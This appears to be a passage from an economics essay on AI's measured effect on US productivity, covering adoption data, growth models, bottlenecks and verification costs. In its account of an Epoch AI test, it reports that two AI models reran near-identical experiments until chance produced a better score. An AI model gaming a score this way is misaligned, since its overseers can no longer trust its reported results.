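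*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by another group of Fed economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), sorts industries into three levels of exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but the gaps between the groups have been fairly steady. If AI were having an effect, the gaps should have widened.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in that sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, grew 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Growth was 2.2% for the whole economy, and the sector's average since 2010 is 7.7%. If the sector produces about 5% of GDP, the 6 points above its average add about 0.3 points to national growth, even though it employs only 1.8% of workers. But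 data centers need expensive equipment and few staff, so some of this gain must be capital deepening, and the figure covers only one year.

Studies of individual workers find larger effects, in both directions. Frey cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they could use AI. The programmers used tools from early 2025, which have improved a great deal since.

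A productivity gain on one task becomes a smaller gain in the company's accounts. If a programmer spends a quarter of the week writing code and AI makes that part 30% faster, the programmer saves about 6% of the week. If the code then waits for a colleague who works no faster than before, the company may not sell any more software.

The Atlanta Fed surveyed about 750 corporate executives, who generally said that AI was making their companies more productive. The gains they perceived were larger than those its researchers could infer from measures such as revenue. According to Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, the researchers attribute the gap to a delay before sales rise. That is plausible, but executives who chose to buy AI also have a reason to think it works. If the researchers are right, the companies that reported the largest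 gains should see their revenue per worker rise fastest over the next year or two.

In March, Goldman Sachs economists similarly found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The bank never forecast a measurable effect before 2027, so this result does not contradict its forecasts.

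Furman's description of companies helps explain how large gains at some of them can produce only a small national gain. He thinks most companies barely use AI, and perhaps one in ten has worked out how to get large gains from it. Others are less productive for now because they have hired people to explore AI and have seen few results so far. If companies producing 10% of output became 8% more productive and companies producing 15% became 2% less productive, the national gain would be 0.8% − 0.3%, or 0.5%.

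### What could hide or flatter the effect

Spending on data centers and the equipment inside them is about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. In Furman's simulation, which uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, the part above the earlier trend has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because about three-quarters of it goes on imports. With the rise in share prices included, GDP is 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 points lower, so roughly half of the extra output comes from extra workers and half from higher output per worker. Even if all of the gain in output per worker came after the buildout began in mid-2024, it inflates productivity growth by little more than a tenth of a point a year.

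The same equipment may depress TFP. A server counts as capital when a company installs it, but the services it makes possible may take years to sell. Until then, the accounts show more input without matching output.

Uncounted work on training and reorganization could hide much more growth, as the J-curve model predicts. To hide half a point of growth each year, companies would have to increase this work every year by about 0.5% of GDP, or $170 billion, and by more once earlier projects began to pay off. That is nearly as much as the increase in data center spending, which has risen above its trend by about 0.6% of GDP a year since mid-2024. A smaller distortion is more plausible, since most companies hardly use AI, and the Federal Reserve (2026) cites a McKinsey finding that most businesses using it are still experimenting or running pilots.

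The price indexes for services, which troubled Greenspan's economists in 1996, could also hide gains from AI. If a translation agency uses AI to halve its prices and translates twice as many documents, its revenue stays the same, and its output will appear flat unless the price index reflects the fall. Software prices, by contrast, have risen, which Carollo and colleagues note is perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians treat the whole rise as inflation, they will miss the improvement in the products.

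Free chatbots can lower GDP when they replace paid services, much as free online maps did. Employees also use AI at work without telling their managers. Any extra output still counts, but surveys may list their employer as not using AI, which makes the productivity gap between companies that use AI and those that don't look smaller than it is.

AI can also inflate productivity figures by making people work harder. A Harvard Business Review study of 200 employees at an American technology company, which Bove describes, found that they used the time AI saved them to do other work and took fewer breaks. If employers don't record the extra effort as hours, it looks like higher productivity.

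Revisions have so far raised the productivity figures. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which lifted average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. In December it raised its growth estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9%, mainly because output had been higher than it first estimated. These revisions are much smaller than the one that raised growth for 1996 from 0.8% to 2.7%, but they are as large as most estimates of AI's contribution.

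The December release also contains a discrepancy like the one that puzzled Greenspan. Output per hour in nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the year, twice as fast as in business generally. If these companies still produce about two-thirds of private business output, as they did in the 1990s, then productivity in the rest of business fell almost 3%, which is hard to believe. Either the corporate figure is too high or the figure for everyone else is too low. The corporate figure is a first estimate, and over two-fifths of the year's gain came in one quarter, so it may not last.

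### Three accounts of the same figures

The evidence fits at least three accounts, which differ mainly in what should happen next.

| | No effect yet | Effect hidden | Effect beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why output per hour sped up | Job changes, new businesses and the release of surplus workers after the pandemic | The same causes, with AI's gains missing from the count | Mostly the same causes, plus a small and growing gain from AI |
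| Why adjusted TFP is weak | Companies have found few better ways of working | Statisticians count the cost of adopting AI but not what it builds | New equipment comes first and better ways of working later |
| What should happen next | Growth falls back toward 1.5% as hiring recovers | Revenue catches up with the gains executives report, and TFP jumps | Industries that use AI heavily pull away from the rest |

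The best explanation for now is that AI is just beginning to raise productivity, given the evidence from the information sector and from companies that have already found large gains. But that effect would be too small to distinguish from zero in the national figures.

It will take a long time to tell from the productivity figures alone whether AI has raised growth. If growth in a typical year differs from its trend by about one percentage point, an eight-year average typically differs by about 0.35 points. It would therefore take about eight years of data for a 0.7-point rise in the trend to be twice the typical error.

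Comparisons between industries should give an answer sooner. Luck and Syverson can repeat their tests once detailed data are available for 2025 and 2026, the years when AI spending became large. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted TFP will show whether companies are getting more from their new equipment or have only bought a lot of it. If hours worked start to grow again and productivity growth stays above 2%, the release of surplus workers can't be the main explanation.

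BLS will publish its first productivity estimate for the last quarter of 2026 on February 4, 2027. No release will show AI's contribution directly, because the national accounts have no line for it. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* found that AI raises productivity, but the result was less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI DATA Act, would have the government collect more data on AI.

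## Which differences between AI and the internet should change a forecast?

AI's ability to do research could change a ten-year forecast more than any other difference from the internet, adding roughly 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year. Faster adoption and heavier investment each justify a smaller increase, of 0.1 to 0.2 points. Work that AI can't do, or that people have to check, makes double-digit growth very unlikely within ten years. These are rough estimates, and they overlap, so adding them together would count some gains twice.

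### Faster adoption

In August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have repeated their survey, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts the share at 60.8% for August 2026. Use of generative AI at work reached about 44% in a third of the time personal computers took.

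Some of AI's lead in adoption speed comes from the choice of starting date. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* measures adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. An early personal computer cost well over $1,000, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. AI spread quickly partly because many people already had computers and internet access.

Most workers use generative AI lightly or not at all. In August 2026 it took up 5.3% of work hours, and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. That share had been 45.2% in May and, according to Nordqvist's (2026) *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, 40.7% in the same survey in November 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that other surveys disagree about whether use at work is rising. *What Work Does Generative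 AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) showed that fewer than half of workers use AI in most occupations. The time savings are even more concentrated, with *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) finding that the 9% of workers who save eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved.

Workers in the Harvard survey reported time savings equal to 2.1% of all work hours. If they had used all of that time to produce more, output per hour would be about 2% higher, roughly four times Furman's estimate of AI's effect so far. They may be overestimating the savings, or spending the time on things their employers don't sell.

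*Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs on how long computers took to raise productivity. For the first four years after the PC went on sale in 1981, Peng found a small drag on productivity in the industries studied. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. If AI followed the same timeline from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the first statistically significant gains would come in 2030 and the peak in 2034.

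Peng gave three reasons for the delay. Chips and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive until the 1990s, applications such as the internet were worth little until many people had joined, and companies had to reorganize their work. The second reason hardly applies to AI, whose users are already online, but the third still does. In the computer era, every dollar spent on hardware needed at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and reorganization. An Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of such spending on AI in 2026, a third of what companies are spending on data centers. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because data centers also train future models and serve foreign customers, but Peng also found that companies were reorganizing more slowly than in the 1990s.

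Suppose AI adds nothing to annual productivity growth through year eight, and its contribution then climbs evenly to Peng's 0.6 points in year 12 and stays there. Assuming it stays there is generous, since the IT boom faded. The table shows how much the timing matters to a ten-year forecast.

| Timing of AI's contribution | Average over 2027–36 (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Same as computers, peaking in 2034 | 0.3 |
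| Two years sooner, peaking in 2032 | 0.4 |
| Three times as fast, peaking in 2026 | 0.6 |

The last row is hard to believe, because Furman's estimate implies that AI has added less than 0.2 points a year so far. Faster adoption is a good reason to reject the forty-year lag of the dynamo story. It also justifies shortening Goldman's timeline by a year or two, which adds about 0.1 points to the forecast.

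### Machines that do research

Email, spreadsheets and the web made it quicker to find, store and send information. AI produces the writing, the code and sometimes the discovery.

Whether AI makes research itself more productive could affect how long faster growth lasts. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo led to further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. If AI is like the microscope, forecasters have less reason to assume that its boom will fade as the IT boom did.

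Economists often describe research with a formula like the one that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use:

growth rate of ideas = q × R / Q³

Here R is research effort, Q is the stock of ideas already found, and q is a constant. The Q³ means ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to grow about 3% a year to keep the stock of ideas growing 1% a year.

If AI doubled research effort overnight, the stock of ideas would grow 2% a year at first instead of 1%, and the extra growth would fade as new ideas became harder to find. The stock would be about 8% larger than otherwise after ten years, and eventually 26% larger (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). If productivity rose in proportion, this would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the first decade.

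A single doubling of effective research effort is therefore not enough for explosive growth. That effort would have to double about every two and a half years to keep ideas growing 10% a year. People who predict explosive growth expect AI to supply those doublings by restoring the feedback loop that Davidson described.

There is now some evidence on whether AI can do research. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. A computer can check both proofs line by line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

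AI has done worse when the answer is harder to check. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had published in a recent paper neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an allowance for slower training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, so the researchers had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match its method, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming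 up with them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* drew a similar line between tasks with an easily verified answer and the rest of research, but the line is moving. Owen and Bye called progress "exceptionally fast". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluator METR, added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

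A proof is finished once someone has checked it, while a new drug or battery still has to be tested and manufactured. So proofs produced by AI are strong evidence that it can do some kinds of research, but weak evidence that it will raise output per hour by 2036.

### What slow sectors do to the total

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding but think double-digit economic growth is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they suggested 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they said they were not making a forecast. They have also bet that US GDP per person will grow less than 15% in every year through 2033.

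One recommendation is to think about how much richer a country will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five things to happen together. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on what it automates. Companies must find buyers and invest enough to supply them. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and automated research must make technology advance explosively. If each had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all five would be about 17%. The actual chance would be higher because very capable AI would make several of them more likely at once.

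Spending on what AI automates is the least obvious of the five differences. Suppose AI raises productivity 30% a year in a third of the economy, while the rest improves 1% a year. By DeLong and Summers's formula, the whole economy grows 10.7% a year at first. But suppose also that a 10% fall in the relative price of the AI sector's products raises the relative quantity sold by only about 5%. As those products get cheaper, the sector's share of spending then shrinks, as happened with lighting.

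| Year | AI sector's share of spending (%) | Growth of the whole economy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 21 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 12 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.1 |

Growth falls by more than half in ten years even though the AI sector is improving as fast as ever. The limit on growth may be whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*).

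Jones and Tonetti worked out the extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

GDP afterward / GDP before = (1 / (1 − s))^(ε / (1 − ε))

Here, s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily people and companies can use more of one thing in place of another. Software is about 2% of GDP, so at ε = 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2%. The next table repeats the calculation for half of all paid work, which is a third of GDP.

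| ε | Total gain in GDP (%) | Extra growth if spread over ten years (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 238 | 12.9 |

Much of the debate about double-digit growth is about the value of this number. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives a gain of nearly 20%, or a little under 2 percentage points a year for a decade. The formula understates the gain because it assumes displaced workers stay idle. If they became nurses and electricians, output in the slow sectors would rise too.

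Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth in income per person, which rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Moll and Imas consider such growth extremely unlikely over a period that ends around 2040. The simulations depend on past automation rates that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. If the true rates were half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

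*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that nothing in their model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognized its building blocks ten years ago. Optimists expect AI to take over the slow tasks too, which would remove the bottleneck. Epoch AI's model gives growth above 20% once AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, which surprised the people who built it.

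*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, includes a scenario with 15% growth in 2030, which assumes that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one on slow sectors, so his models can produce either result, depending on how much work AI does and how soon.

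Demand could be a further limit. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, argues that large-scale automation would shift output from consumption toward investment. AI companies would then sell to a shrinking consumer market, which would reduce the return on further innovation.

Slow steps also limit research. If AI did half of research (by cost) with infinite productivity, research output would double at ε = 0.5 but rise only about 35% at ε = 0.3. By the formula for ideas, a 35% increase adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the first decade, compared with 0.8 for a doubling.

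Bottlenecks strengthen the case for staying near the long-run average and are a good reason to reject a forecast of 10% annual GDP growth for the next decade, but they don't establish that growth will be 4% to 5%. If hours grow 0.4% a year, GDP growth of 4% to 5% requires productivity growth of about 3.6% to 4.6%, which is above the top of Müller and Watson's 90% range. Economists who doubt the AI companies' forecasts can therefore still be far more optimistic than the historical record supports.

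### The cost of checking

Frey thinks AI will fall short of the computer era because of another bottleneck. A spreadsheet could spread a bad input, but its arithmetic was reliable. AI can make mistakes that look right, so someone who knows the subject has to check its work. Frey calls the time this takes a "verification tax".

Suppose a letter takes an hour to write. If AI drafts it in 5 minutes and checking takes 10, the writer saves 45 minutes. If the document is instead a legal argument that takes 50 minutes to check, the writer saves only 5 minutes. Frey gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, which filed a court motion with invented citations that the opposing lawyers found. A survey of workers about how much time AI saves them would miss the time those lawyers spent.

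Andrew McAfee had made the case for optimism a few months earlier in his newsletter, geekway, quoting a colleague who had written 10,000 lines of usable code in one day. Nobody can read that much code carefully in a day, so either automated tests must have done most of the checking or nobody did it. Programming and mathematics have quick, reliable tests, and where such tests exist, they are the best reply to Frey. Much office work has no such tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

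Frey thinks companies will need audit trails, professional standards and insurance before they can rely on AI more widely, and these take longer to develop than new models. He also worries that firms will stop training the junior staff who would later do the checking. His argument therefore supports a longer lag as well as a smaller gain. If checking used up half the time workers say they save, the 2% gain in output per hour would fall to 1%.

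His conclusion is less pessimistic than it sounds. Productivity growth was about 1.6 percentage points faster during the IT boom than before it. AI could fall short of that and still raise annual productivity growth by a full point, much more than most economists expect.

### Spending and share prices

Since mid-2024, data center spending has risen above its earlier trend by about 0.6% of GDP a year, nearly three times as fast as IT investment rose between 1995 and 2000. It is 2.5% of GDP, compared with 4.6% for IT investment in 2000, but the 2000 figure covered all computers, software and communications equipment.

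Suppose the extra spending stays at 1.5% of GDP for ten years, and each year the equipment loses 20% of its value and earns 30%, leaving a profit of 10%. After ten years the extra equipment is worth about 6.7% of GDP and produces about 2% of GDP a year. This adds 0.2 points a year to labor productivity growth and nothing to TFP growth. A forecaster should add less if customers do not pay enough for the equipment to earn 30%.

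A fall in share prices is a much weaker reason to change the forecast. In a simple formula, a company's value is its yearly profit divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect. With a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5%, a company earning $1 a year is worth about $33. If the required return rises to 9%, perhaps because interest rates went up, the value drops by a quarter to $25, even though expectations about AI have not changed.

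Even when investors become more pessimistic, they are judging profits rather than productivity. The same fall in share prices would follow if they expected profits to grow by 4% instead of 5%. If the companies' profits are 2% of GDP, that slower growth would directly take only 0.02 percentage points off economic growth. Profits may also disappoint because competition has passed the gains on to customers, whose own productivity would still rise.

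Past crashes don't show a clear pattern either. Productivity grew faster after the crash of 2000, while TFP growth in US manufacturing fell sharply after the crash of 1929.

A crash could still do harm by causing a recession or cutting off investment. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in July that a slower payoff from AI could bring down share prices and tip the economy into recession. If companies abandoned the extra spending on data centers, most of the 0.2 points would disappear.

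### One boom to compare with

All these adjustments start from a single case, the IT boom, which is the best documented. Peng's study covers many industries, but they all went through the same fall in chip prices and the same recessions, so their lags are not independent evidence. One boom can't show how much lags vary between technologies. They seem to vary a lot, since factories took about forty years to benefit from electricity, while the effect of computers appeared in national productivity figures about 15 years after the PC.

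A forecaster could choose a wider comparison class, the set of past cases used to judge what is normal.

| Comparison class | Number of cases | What it suggests for US productivity |
|---|---|---|
| The IT boom | 1 | About 3% a year for nine years, after a lag |
| Electricity and IT | 2 | A boom after 15 to 40 years |
| Decades since 1947 | About 8 | 0.8% to 2.6% a year, two times in three |
| The farming and industrial revolutions | 2 | Growth many times faster, but over centuries |

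Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote a paper on explosive growth, prefers the last of these. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, he pointed out that growth has been much faster since the industrial revolution than before it, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers. On this view, great accelerations are something of a historical norm. But there have been two in about 10,000 years, and neither took place within a decade.

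Forecasts that rank AI above the internet often predict modest productivity gains. According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America ranked AI above both electricity and the internet and said the eventual productivity boom could be ten times larger than the 0.1% effect visible so far. That would be one percentage point, which is smaller than the IT boom in the United States.

Forecasters can give each class a probability instead of choosing one. Suppose an ordinary decade brings growth of 2% a year and a revolutionary one 10%. A forecaster who gives a revolutionary decade a 2% chance should expect average growth of 2.2%, and one who gives it a 10% chance should expect 2.8%. Both would still name about 2% as the most likely outcome. The internet era offers little help in choosing between those two probabilities, because it contained no decade of 10% growth.
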